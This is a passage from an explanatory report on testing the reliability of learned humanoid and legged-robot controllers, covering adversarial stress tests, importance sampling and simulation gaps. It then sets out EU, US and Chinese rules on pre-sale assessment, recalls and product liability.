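If $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half. So after eight weeks without an event, the fleet of 10,000 robots would have even odds of an event in the next eight weeks.

Engineers usually have an opinion about a controller's reliability before testing it, because they know how they built it and how earlier ones performed, but this knowledge gives limited assurance. By Laplace's rule of succession, a development method that has succeeded in all $n$ earlier projects will succeed in the next with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short, and ten proven controllers would be a long record for a humanoid manufacturer.

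Correcting faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because testing tends to expose the frequent faults first. For one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini report that total testing time rose about twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A test fleet would almost certainly miss a fault like that, but the 10,000 robots would together encounter it about every two years.

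Each correction can also introduce a new fault, and the two researchers saw no way to gain confidence in a correction except by running the software for a long time again. A manufacturer that retrains its controller after every fall therefore keeps losing much of the evidence it has collected. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

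Computers have since made very long simulated tests affordable. A simulator that ran 4,000 copies of a robot at ten times real speed would log 3 million hours in about three days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up and the program that judges each run can be trusted. They also rejected the fixed numerical limit that some readers had drawn from their earlier paper. What testing can show depends on the system and the testing budget.

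### An adversary that searches for falls

Most random tests are wasted on situations that the robot handles easily. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich instead trained a second neural network, called an adversary, to make the four-legged robot ANYmal fall. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* describes the experiments.

They started in simulation with a simple controller that had no cameras and walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. Four standard push tests used forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis:

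- a constant push in a random direction
- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- pushes of maximum force whose direction changed every two seconds
- a single impact that lasted 0.2 seconds

The robot did not fall in 1,000 trials. The adversary had the same limit on force and made it fall every time.

The $3/n$ rule puts the chance of a fall below 0.3% after 1,000 trials without a fall. This bound applies only to pushes chosen the way the test chose them, so it doesn't conflict with the adversary's success. The adversary received the robot's posture and speed fifty times a second and adjusted its push accordingly.

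The adversary also learned by reinforcement learning. In simplified form, its training maximised:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(-1 + r_{\text{aux}}\right)\right] - c\,L(\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the adversary's weights. The adversary loses a point for every control cycle in which the robot stays up. The term $r_{\text{aux}}$ adds rewards for making the robot lean, shake or overload its motors, which helps the adversary make progress before it has caused a fall. The term $L(\phi)$ measures how sharply the adversary's output can change, and the constant $c$ sets the size of the penalty for it. Without this penalty, the adversary switched back and forth between extremes, which real disturbances rarely do.

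The researchers also tested whether people could find the same weakness. They gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, which controlled the pushes and some of the walking commands. Three succeeded, after 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary slowed to human speed and without access to the joint readings needed 1.4 seconds. Manufacturers that rely on engineers pushing a robot by hand before release could therefore miss such a weakness.

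The adversary next targeted a much stronger controller, which had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. This time it altered the walking commands and the robot's estimate of its own orientation. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in the physical test, where the researchers triggered a stop just before it hit the ground. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed up in both.

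Errors of this size occur in normal use. The researchers measured errors of almost 3 degrees in the robot's orientation estimate on a flat indoor floor. The sequence, however, was unusual. In simulation, the adversary could not topple this controller using only one of commands, orientation errors or pushes, but it could using any two together. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly argued that software in general fails more from particular combinations of events than from too much stress of one kind. A test that pushes the robot harder and harder until it falls would miss such a combination.

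The researchers gave the controller further training in which 5% of the disturbances came from the adversary. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also kept its balance better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, with no significant loss of accuracy in following commands.

But a single round of retraining may not be enough. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a controller without sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to one side. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes, but a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the other side. Even when an adversary finds no weakness, some may remain, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding them all.

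### What an adversary's success means

The main objection is that nobody in a warehouse chooses a robot's sensor errors to make it fall, so a sequence of errors that would do so may be too rare to matter. The paper calls the risk "non-negligible" but does not estimate how often such a sequence would occur by chance.

An invented example shows how hard it is to guess how often a fall would occur. Suppose that a fall requires ten successive errors, each with a one-in-four chance of pointing the right way to cause it, and that a new sequence begins every second. A matching sequence would then occur about once in 290 hours of walking. If the fall required 20 such errors, it would occur about once in 300 million hours. Real errors are not independent, as these are, but whether a fault is serious or harmless could still depend on details that the experiment did not measure.

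Hand-engineered controllers can have such weaknesses too. In simulation, an adversary toppled a small four-legged robot that used model predictive control. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary tests miss failures, but it gives little reason to think that learned controllers have more of them than hand-engineered ones.

An adversary also finds only the kinds of faults it is rewarded for causing. When the ETH researchers rewarded it only for lowering the controller's reward, it made the robot walk badly but not fall. A search for falls would miss the invented recovery kick, because the kick keeps the robot upright. To find it, engineers would have to reward the adversary for causing fast foot movements. This is feasible, since the researchers trained other adversaries to make the robot hit its own leg or overload a knee motor.

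Later work on a humanoid makes the weaknesses look less artificial. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained an adversary against controllers for the Unitree G1. The adversary could alter sensor readings, joint targets and motor strength, but each change carried a small penalty, so it learned to wait until the robot was vulnerable. In one simulated run, it did nothing while the robot crossed flat ground, then intervened briefly as the robot prepared to climb stairs, and the robot fell.

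| How the controller was trained | Success in simulation, random disturbances | Success in simulation, learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Without disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| With domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Against an adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The random disturbances and the adversary had the same limits. A developer who tested only with random disturbances would have seen a 94.4% success rate, with no sign that the rate fell to zero against the adversary. The 95.7% in the last row is less conclusive than it looks, because that controller had been trained against this kind of attack, and a newly trained adversary might still find another way to make it fail.

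Zhang and colleagues then tested two of the controllers on real slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, with 20 trials per controller on each. The robot succeeded in 64 of 100 trials after training with domain randomisation and in 90 of 100 after training against the adversary. This improvement is the best evidence here that the search finds problems that matter in use, because removing only contrived weaknesses should have made little difference on real terrain. Training against the adversary may also have helped for a more general reason, such as being harder.

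### Estimating how often a failure would occur

An adversary can show that a failure is possible. To decide whether a controller is ready for release, engineers also need to know how often the failure would happen. Importance sampling helps by testing risky conditions much more often than they occur in use and then correcting for the excess:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,f(x_i), \qquad\qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

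Here $x_i$ describes the conditions of test $i$, such as the direction and strength of a shove, and $f(x_i)$ is 1 if the test ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$ is how common those conditions are in use divided by how common they are in the tests. If engineers test a condition 100 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure under that condition counts as one hundredth of a failure.

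Suppose that one shove in 1,000 catches the robot while it is turning on one foot, and that the robot kicks after one in ten of these. The true rate is then one kick in 10,000 shoves, so 1,000 ordinary tests have about a 90% chance of showing no kicks. If half of the tests instead target the moments when the robot is turning on one foot, about 500 shoves catch it there and about 50 end in a kick. These shoves are about 500 times as common in the tests as in real use, so each kick counts as 1/500 of a kick. The 50 kicks therefore count as 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives the true rate of one in 10,000.

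The other half of the tests still use ordinary shoves to check for failures elsewhere, but they offer limited protection. If a different trigger caused one additional kick in every 10,000 shoves, those 500 tests would have a 95% chance of missing it, and the estimate would usually be half the true rate. The weights can also be wrong. If people in a crowded warehouse bump into turning robots ten times as often as the engineers assumed, those kicks will be ten times as frequent as estimated.

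Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, added a guaranteed upper limit to the estimate. They begin with a set of starting conditions from which a simplified model predicts that a machine will stay safe. An algorithm tries some of these in a more detailed simulation, learns roughly where the failures lie, and directs part of the later tests there. With a probability of at least $1-\beta$, the true failure probability is then no higher than:

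$$\varepsilon = \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

$\hat{V}$ is the variance of the weighted results, and $\alpha$ is the share of tests aimed at the suspected failures. A single failure can have a weight of at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, and including this factor in the limit accounts for failures that the search missed.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated machines. The first was a car that had to brake behind another. Its brakes were much stronger in the simplified model than in the detailed one, so 0.8% of the supposedly safe starting conditions led to a collision. These lay in a small region at the edge of the set, and the new limit approached the true figure much faster than one from ordinary random tests.

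The second machine was a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million tests, the upper limit on its failure probability was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% without it, while the true figure was about 1.37%. Importance sampling helped only slightly, presumably in part because the algorithm's estimate of the dangerous region missed some failures. Neither machine had a learned controller, and a robot manufacturer would have to rule out failures far rarer than the drone's.

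With few tests, the guarantee is also loose. For the 1,000 shoves in the example above, the limit at 95% confidence would be about 1.7%, although the estimate is 0.01%. After a million shoves, it would fall to about 0.012%, roughly the same as with a million ordinary tests, and the targeted tests would give a lower limit only beyond that. Nobody will shove a real robot a million times, so the method depends on a simulator. The resulting guarantee holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions match reality well enough, as DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* acknowledges. (DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, helped to develop the method.)

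### Do simulated robots fail when real ones do?

*SimFoundry* (2026) reports results for the same controllers on real robots and in simulated copies of the same tasks. Converted into failure rates, two of the tasks look like this:

| Task | Controller | Failures on the real robot | Failures in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishes | π0 | 0% | 66% |
| Stacking dishes | π0.5 | 0% | 36% |
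| Stacking dishes | GR00T N1.6 | 60% | 100% |
| Storing a marker | π0 | 52% | 96% |
| Storing a marker | π0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| Storing a marker | GR00T N1.6 | 68% | 100% |

Simulators can make a controller look better or worse than it is, so a tester can't apply a standard correction. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five controllers on a cheap robot arm and in a simulated copy of it, and the simulated success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points too high. In *DREAM* (2026), nearly all the simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points too low.

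All three simulators ranked the controllers correctly on these tasks, at least when the real results differed. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) proposes judging simulators mainly by whether they preserve such rankings and the pattern of failures. That makes sense for a company choosing between two versions of a controller. But a correct ranking doesn't show how often a robot fails, so it can't establish that a robot kicks less than once in a million hours.

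These comparisons concern arms that handle objects, mostly with controllers that learned from demonstrations. Walking adds slips and impacts, which are hard to simulate, and the results are mixed. In *HuGo* (2026), researchers took the programs that best directed a Unitree G1's learned whole-body controller in simulation and tested them 15 times each on the real robot. The best program for one task succeeded 14 times and the best for another succeeded ten times, both close to their simulated rates, but some of the others did worse than in simulation. Even the match for the first program is rough, because 14 successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to 32%.

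*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports a worse mismatch on Agility's Digit, where a learned controller failed outright when the real robot had to walk backwards. The paper's method for adjusting the simulator to match data from the robot found no settings that reproduced the fall. More testing in that simulator, whether random, adversarial or weighted, would not have revealed the problem.

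Some developers now replace the simulator's hand-written physics with a neural network that predicts how the robot will move, which can introduce further errors. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes controllers for the legged robot ANYmal that were trained in learned simulators and then run in a conventional one. Controllers from three rebuilt simulators scored between 3.79 and 5.13 in training, compared with 2.07 for one from the published simulator. In the conventional simulator, the three higher-scoring controllers fell in every episode, while the lower-scoring one fell in 10%. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) also reports a learned model that predicted stable walking for a controller that failed catastrophically in the reference simulator. Neither comparison involves a real robot, but in both, controllers that could not walk in the other simulator would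 have passed a test in the learned one.

Simulators are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. The attack that the ETH adversary learned in simulation also worked on the real ANYmal. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of testing methods, reports that a search inside a learned video simulator found unsafe behaviour by Google's Gemini Robotics controllers, which then recurred on a real robot. Engineers can check a suspected fault with a few real trials, but a simulated result that shows no faults is much harder to check.

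The review also describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few that engineers repeat on the real robot. A simple correction of this kind is:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{real}} = \hat{p}_{\text{sim}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - s_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the real robot fails in paired trial $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $s_i$ is the same for the simulated robot. Suppose a controller fails in 2% of 100,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, the real robot fails four times when the simulated one succeeds, and the simulated one fails once when the real one succeeds. The correction adds 6 percentage points, which gives an estimated failure rate of 8%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The real robot's four failures in 50 trials would have given the same 8% on their own, with a slightly smaller margin, so the simulated runs did not improve the estimate. In tests of SureSim,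 simulation also added no precision when its results predicted real ones poorly, but it did add precision when they predicted them well.

Even if the real and simulated robots agreed in all 50 paired trials, the trials could miss a rare fault. By the $3/n$ rule, the robots could still disagree in up to 6% of cases. To show that the simulator misses fewer than one kick in 10,000 shoves, engineers would need about 30,000 paired trials with no disagreements.

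## Who must show that learned behaviour is safe, and when?

Tests before release can't rule out every rare fault, so lawmakers have to decide how much evidence is enough and who must produce it. They can require an outside body to examine the controller before sale, let the manufacturer assess its own product, or rely mainly on reports and recalls after sale. Most legal systems mix these approaches. People disagree about which one lawmakers should rely on most when thousands of robots run the same learned controller.

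### Before sale or after it

The argument for outside assessment is that a manufacturer selling 5,000 robots with the same weights exposes everyone near them to the same fault from the first day. The engineers who wrote the reward function are also less likely than outsiders to notice what it leaves out. In the York researchers' delivery-vehicle demonstration, the independent team found failures that the developers' tests had missed. Outside checks also cost little per robot in a large fleet. A €500,000 assessment would add €100 to the price of each robot in a fleet of 5,000, but €10,000 in a fleet of 50.

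But an outside assessor can't find a fault by inspecting the weights any better than the manufacturer can. Suppose the invented recovery kick occurs once in 100,000 hours of ordinary work. An assessor who watched ten robots for 1,000 hours each would have about a 10% chance of seeing it. Shoving the robots on purpose would be far more likely to reveal the kick, but the assessor would have to think of that test, and each new version of the controller would need testing again.

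A manufacturer that assesses its own controller has the training records, the simulator and the logs from earlier versions, and it can rerun thousands of tests overnight. It will also have to pay if its assessment is wrong. But the company judging the evidence also wants to ship the product, which can lead to mistakes even if it is honest. For example, Bora's automatic check approved a leg lift in which the robot never lifted its leg. A detailed standard would leave the manufacturer less discretion, but the standard for balancing robots is unfinished.

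Those who favour correction after sale reply that some faults appear only when a whole fleet is in use. If 5,000 robots work eight hours a day, they cover 40,000 hours daily and produce the kick every two and a half days. Tesla withdrew its faulty braking update within hours of the first complaints. But this approach tests the robots on the public. Somebody has to notice and report the fault, an authority needs the power to act, and the correction has to work. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the whole fleet had received the correction.

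The right balance between assessment before release and correction afterwards depends on how often the fault appears. A competent assessor should always detect a kick that follows one in 20 hard shoves. If the kick requires a rare combination of load, stride and floor, every assessor will probably miss it, and the law then has to ensure that the first injury quickly leads to a correction on every affected robot.

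### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most machines with moving parts, including industrial robots, but excludes road vehicles, military and police machines, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories.

Whether the regulation covers a humanoid for the home is less certain. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU laws on electrical or radio equipment cover them. A washing machine with Wi-Fi fits that exclusion, and a manufacturer might argue that a robot that does housework does too. If the argument succeeded, radio-equipment and general product-safety law would govern the robot instead.

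A manufacturer must assess the risks, meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, document the design, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Who checks this work depends on two lists in an annex:

- For products on neither list, the manufacturer checks its own work.
- For products in Part B, the manufacturer may do so only if it follows harmonised standards (or similar official specifications) that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard written to match the law.
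- For products in Part A, a notified body must take part. This is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories in Part A. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two cover "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", one in safety components and the other in systems built into machines.

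This regulation defines a safety component as a separately sold part that the machine could work without or that an ordinary part could replace. A humanoid's balance controller doesn't fit that definition, because it comes built in and the robot can't walk without it. If the controller falls under Part A at all, it does so as a built-in system, and the notified body would then assess only that system.

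Humanoids as such are on neither list, but the European Commission could add them without a new law. A category can be put in Part B if it poses a serious inherent risk. Part A also requires at least one other condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks. Both conditions currently seem to apply to humanoids. The criteria also include how many people a hazard could affect, and the Commission must consider serious close calls as well as accidents. A shared fault in a large fleet would therefore be relevant even before it injured many people.

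### Is a frozen controller "self-evolving"?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a robot that adjusts its own weights while it works. Most of the controllers described earlier stop learning before sale, and it is arguable whether the term covers them.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that controllers that stop learning before sale are still covered. On its reading, their behaviour evolves during training and appears in operation, so it doesn't matter whether learning continues after sale. Most machine-learning components in machinery would then need to meet the stricter requirements. Intertek sells assessments and would gain from this reading, but the argument has some merit, because an unintended behaviour such as the kick is just as hard to predict from frozen weights as from changing ones.

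The wording suggests the opposite. The risk assessment rules refer to hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, which suggests changes after the sale. The control system rules restrict changes that the machine makes to its own settings, including during a "learning phase", but a frozen network does not change itself.

The law's history also counts against Intertek's reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed software ensuring safety functions "including AI systems", but the final text has the narrower phrase. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, defines an AI system as one that "may" adapt after deployment, which includes frozen networks.

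The preamble partly supports each side. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) reproduces the version that Parliament adopted, in which the preamble describes machines that "can learn to perform new actions" and become more autonomous. That sounds like learning in use. But the same passage concludes that the regulation should cover the safety risks of new digital technologies, and a frozen controller poses some of those risks.

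A controller frozen before sale probably falls outside the wording, though no court has ruled on this because the rules do not yet apply. Digit's network is an intermediate case. It has an internal memory, so its responses change with recent events although its weights do not. A lawyer could call that "partially" self-evolving, but on that reading many ordinary control programs would qualify too. The wording more plausibly covers a fleet whose software retrains itself on new experience and installs the result without an engineer's approval.

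Even a self-evolving controller belongs in Part A only if it ensures a safety function, which is a function that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Kneeling because a person has come too close is a safety function, unlike walking to a shelf, so a learned controller that performs the kneel is arguably part of that function.

| Learned software | Frozen before sale | Changes its own weights in use |
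|---|---|---|
| Controller that walks, with a separate system protecting people | Manufacturer's own assessment | Manufacturer's own assessment |
| Controller that performs a protective stop or kneel | Disputed, probably the manufacturer's own assessment | Outside assessment |
| Person detector sold as a separate safety device | Outside assessment unless harmonised standards cover it | Outside assessment |

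A self-evolving controller would therefore get an outside assessment if it lowered the robot gently in an emergency, but not if it only walked and the emergency stop cut the power, even though the kick comes from ordinary walking and balancing.

### What the manufacturer has to foresee

The essential requirements apply no matter who does the checking. The manufacturer must consider the intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse", identify the hazards, and estimate how severe and probable the harm is. It must then eliminate hazards through design where possible, protect people from those that remain, and only then warn users about any remaining risks. If the manufacturer could practically reduce the leg speed, a label telling people not to bump into the robot would be a poor way to address the kick.

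How much the law requires depends on what counts as foreseeable. Workers in narrow aisles obviously bump into robots, and a hazard and operability study could list the kick in advance, even though nobody could have predicted exactly which sensor readings would trigger it. The regulation refers to hazards and hazardous situations, so a manufacturer would struggle to excuse the kick by arguing that its trigger was obscure.

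Control systems must be designed so that errors in their logic do not lead to hazardous situations. The same section begins with a broader duty to design control systems that prevent hazardous situations from arising. That duty would probably cover the kick even if the manufacturer argued that it was not an error, on the grounds that the controller did what it was rewarded for.

Additional rules apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to work with some autonomy:

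- They must stay within their defined task and movement space.
- Somebody must be able to correct them at all times.
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- The risk assessment must include hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the intended evolution.

If the term doesn't cover frozen controllers, these additional rules don't apply to them. A manufacturer could still see the movement limit as good practice.

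All machines must be able to identify the software they need to operate safely, and logs of safety-software versions must be kept for five years after each upload. This would help an investigator find which robots had a faulty controller, if the controller counts as safety software. National authorities can also demand source code or "programming logic" when they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, and humans cannot understand 700,000 weights. An authority that wanted to understand the kick would learn more from the reward function and the simulator settings.

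The regulation also allows for the possibility that the state of the art may prevent a manufacturer from meeting every objective, but the design must then come as close as possible. That is realistic, but people can still dispute what was possible. An adversary that searches for dangerous foot movements would be strong evidence that a manufacturer could have found the kick.

### How the 2026 omnibus changed the AI rules

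The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It originally would have required manufacturers of machines with high-risk AI to satisfy both the Act and the machinery rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, ended most of this overlap when it came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly.

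According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, the Machinery Regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must add requirements to it that reflect those of the AI Act, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in products begin.

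Manufacturers welcomed the change. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that it would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. This figure is the association's own estimate of duplicated costs, so it doesn't show what a single good assessment would cost.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI responsible for protecting workers is no longer directly covered by rules written for AI. *AI Omnibus deal*, from the digital-rights network EDRi, also criticises the move towards sector-specific rules. The omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so whether protection weakens depends largely on what the Commission writes. Until the Commission's additions apply, workers will have the general machinery requirements without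 the AI-specific ones, possibly for about 18 months after January 2027. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) likewise concluded that the omnibus does not introduce immediate new obligations for all machinery.

The additions may not cover a frozen walking controller, even after 2028. They will apply only to AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. AI in a product meets that definition only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law requires an outside assessment of the product.

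The omnibus makes it easy for a walking controller to count as a safety component under the AI Act. The term excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience, but covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, such as a balance controller in a 129 kg robot. To be high-risk, however, the controller must also require an outside assessment, which depends on the lists in the Machinery Regulation and so on the dispute over "self-evolving" behaviour. If the frozen controller is on neither list, it is probably not high-risk, and the new duties to monitor and report would not apply to it. The Commission could close this gap by adding humanoids to Part A.

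### When an update counts as a new machine

A change made after sale can oblige somebody to assess the robot again. The European Union's Machinery Regulation calls such a change a substantial modification. The change may be physical or digital, and it must meet all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
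- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a warehouse company hires a contractor to retrain its humanoids to walk faster. The faster robots need a larger safety distance and a new person detector, which the contractor has to connect to the safety system. If the robots' original manufacturer did not plan for this change, the contractor becomes the legal manufacturer of the modified robots and must assess them. This applies even if the contractor leaves out the detector, because its legal status depends on what the change requires. Householders who modify their own robots for their own use are exempt.

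The manufacturer's own updates are harder to classify. In the ordinary sense of the word, any retraining the manufacturer decides on is planned, so it can never be a substantial modification, even if it replaces every weight in 5,000 robots. A stricter reading would count a change as planned only if the manufacturer had foreseen that particular change when it sold the robot. A correction for the kick might then be a substantial modification, since a robot with slower legs falls more often and may need extra measures to keep it stable.

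The text doesn't settle the question, but the first reading is more natural. The manufacturer still has duties under that reading. The regulation defines a machine's lifetime to include digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees, and the risk assessment covers the whole lifetime. New robots sold with the retrained controller must meet the requirements in full. If a notified body approved the original type, the manufacturer must also tell that body about changes that may affect conformity.

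### Who pays for the injury

Liability law determines who must compensate an injured person, which gives manufacturers a financial reason to look for faults that no assessor will check. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. Two people injured by robots running the same learned controller could therefore have different rights, depending on when each robot was placed on the market.

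Under the new directive, the injured person needs to prove only that the product was defective, that harm occurred and that the defect caused it, not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, so a company that supplied the controller can be liable along with the robot's manufacturer.

A warehouse worker with a broken leg could have no realistic chance of proving a defect in a neural network. A court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers can try to rebut these presumptions.

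A manufacturer normally isn't liable if the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. In most member states, a manufacturer can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant to this test. The defence therefore looks weak for a kick that already published methods of searching for dangerous responses would have found.

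In its 2015 *Boston Scientific* judgment (case C-503/13), the EU's Court of Justice held that if products in a series have a potential defect, a court may classify any one of them as defective without proof that that unit has the defect. The case concerned pacemakers, some of which had a component that could degrade and drain the battery early. German health insurers sought the cost of replacing the devices without proving that each one had the fault. The court also counted the cost of the replacement surgery as damage.

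The court stressed how vulnerable pacemaker patients are and how much safety they are entitled to expect. People working next to a humanoid can usually step back, so a later court might treat robots differently. The preamble of the new directive keeps the court's reasoning for products with an especially high risk, such as life-sustaining medical devices. The argument is stronger for robots in one respect, because every robot with the same weights has the kick, while only some of the pacemakers would have failed.

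The judgment would mainly help someone who has been hurt and whose robot's logs are missing or unclear. That person could use tests on other robots to show the defect, but would still have to show that it caused the injury. The judgment would not let 5,000 owners claim damages just because their robots might kick. Unlike the pacemaker patients, who had surgery, they would only have to install an update, and the directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself.

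### Which US agency could act?

American road-vehicle law relies heavily on correcting defects after sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and they must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of identifying it and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall if they refuse. The Waymo and Tesla reports discussed earlier came from this system. But the law covers vehicles made mainly for public roads, so it does not cover a humanoid robot in a warehouse or kitchen.

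The Consumer Product Safety Commission is responsible for robots used at home. A company must report to the commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial product hazard. The statute explicitly makes the number of defective products relevant, so the size of the fleet matters. After a hearing, the commission can order the company to repair the product, replace it or refund the price. Most recalls are voluntary agreements reached without a hearing.

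The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), or a state agency with the same role, is mainly responsible for the safety of robots at work. OSHA regulates employers and has no specific standard for humanoids, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can fine a warehouse that keeps using a robot known to kick, but it can't order the manufacturer to correct the other robots.

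If the manufacturer also sells the model to households, the consumer agency may have authority over it. A model sold only to businesses would generally not be a consumer product, so no federal agency would have recall power over it comparable to NHTSA's unless a special law applied, such as the one for medical devices. Injured workers could sue the manufacturer under state law. In many states they would need to show that a safer design was feasible, and the manufacturer could respond that a robot falls far more often if it takes small steps instead of kicking.

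### China's standards and register

In 2026 China published a standards system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a physical body), drawn up by a technical committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The system includes a part on safety and ethics. It is a plan for a family of standards, so a limit on how hard a robot may kick, for example, would require someone to write the relevant standard.

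China's Standardization Law requires manufacturers to follow mandatory national standards, while recommended standards are voluntary unless another law or a contract requires them. A voluntary test for leg speed could still become influential if large buyers insisted on it.

China's register gives individual robots an identity, which could make it possible to find robots that have changed owners in any recall. For a shared fault, however, the authority needs to know which controller each robot is running. Two robots made on the same day may have different weights if only one received an update, so a register of serial numbers would also need to list each robot's current software version.

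Older laws govern how defects are corrected after sale. The Civil Code requires a manufacturer that discovers a defect to take timely measures, such as issuing warnings, stopping sales or recalling the product. If it delays and the harm grows, it is liable for the additional harm. The State Administration for Market Regulation can also order recalls of consumer products. A humanoid sold only to factories may not count as a consumer product, but its manufacturer still has the duty under the Civil Code.

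### One kick in 5,000 robots

Suppose a manufacturer sells 5,000 humanoids during 2027, 4,000 to warehouses and 1,000 to homes. All run the same frozen controller. After being shoved, one robot kicks a warehouse worker and breaks her leg. Engineers repeat the shove on another robot, which kicks too. At the rates used above, the fleet will kick about 12 times in a 30-day month. If one kick in ten hits somebody, roughly one more person will be hurt during the month the engineers spend retraining the controller.

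| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before sale | Probably the manufacturer's own | No federal approval of the robot's movements | Depends on whether a mandatory standard applies |
| The 4,000 robots at work | Authorities can require a correction or a recall | OSHA can act against employers | The manufacturer must correct the defect |
| The 1,000 robots at home | As at work, or under general product-safety law | The consumer agency can order a repair, replacement or refund | The market regulator can order a recall |
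| Help in finding the robots | Records of safety-software versions | Mainly the manufacturer's own records | Identity register |

In the European Union, the manufacturer must act immediately once it has reason to believe that the robots do not meet the requirements. It must correct all the affected robots and inform the authorities in every member state where it sold them. Because the duty covers every affected robot, the fact that the behaviour was reproduced on a second robot matters more than the number of injuries. An authority could still require action if the company insisted that its controller met every requirement, because the regulation also covers compliant machines that turn out to be dangerous. Authorities have the same powers over robots sold before January 2027 under the old directive.

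In European law, a "recall" means getting the product back from its users, and an update sent over the internet is a "corrective action". NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, calls such an update a recall. This difference could confuse anyone comparing European and US recall counts.

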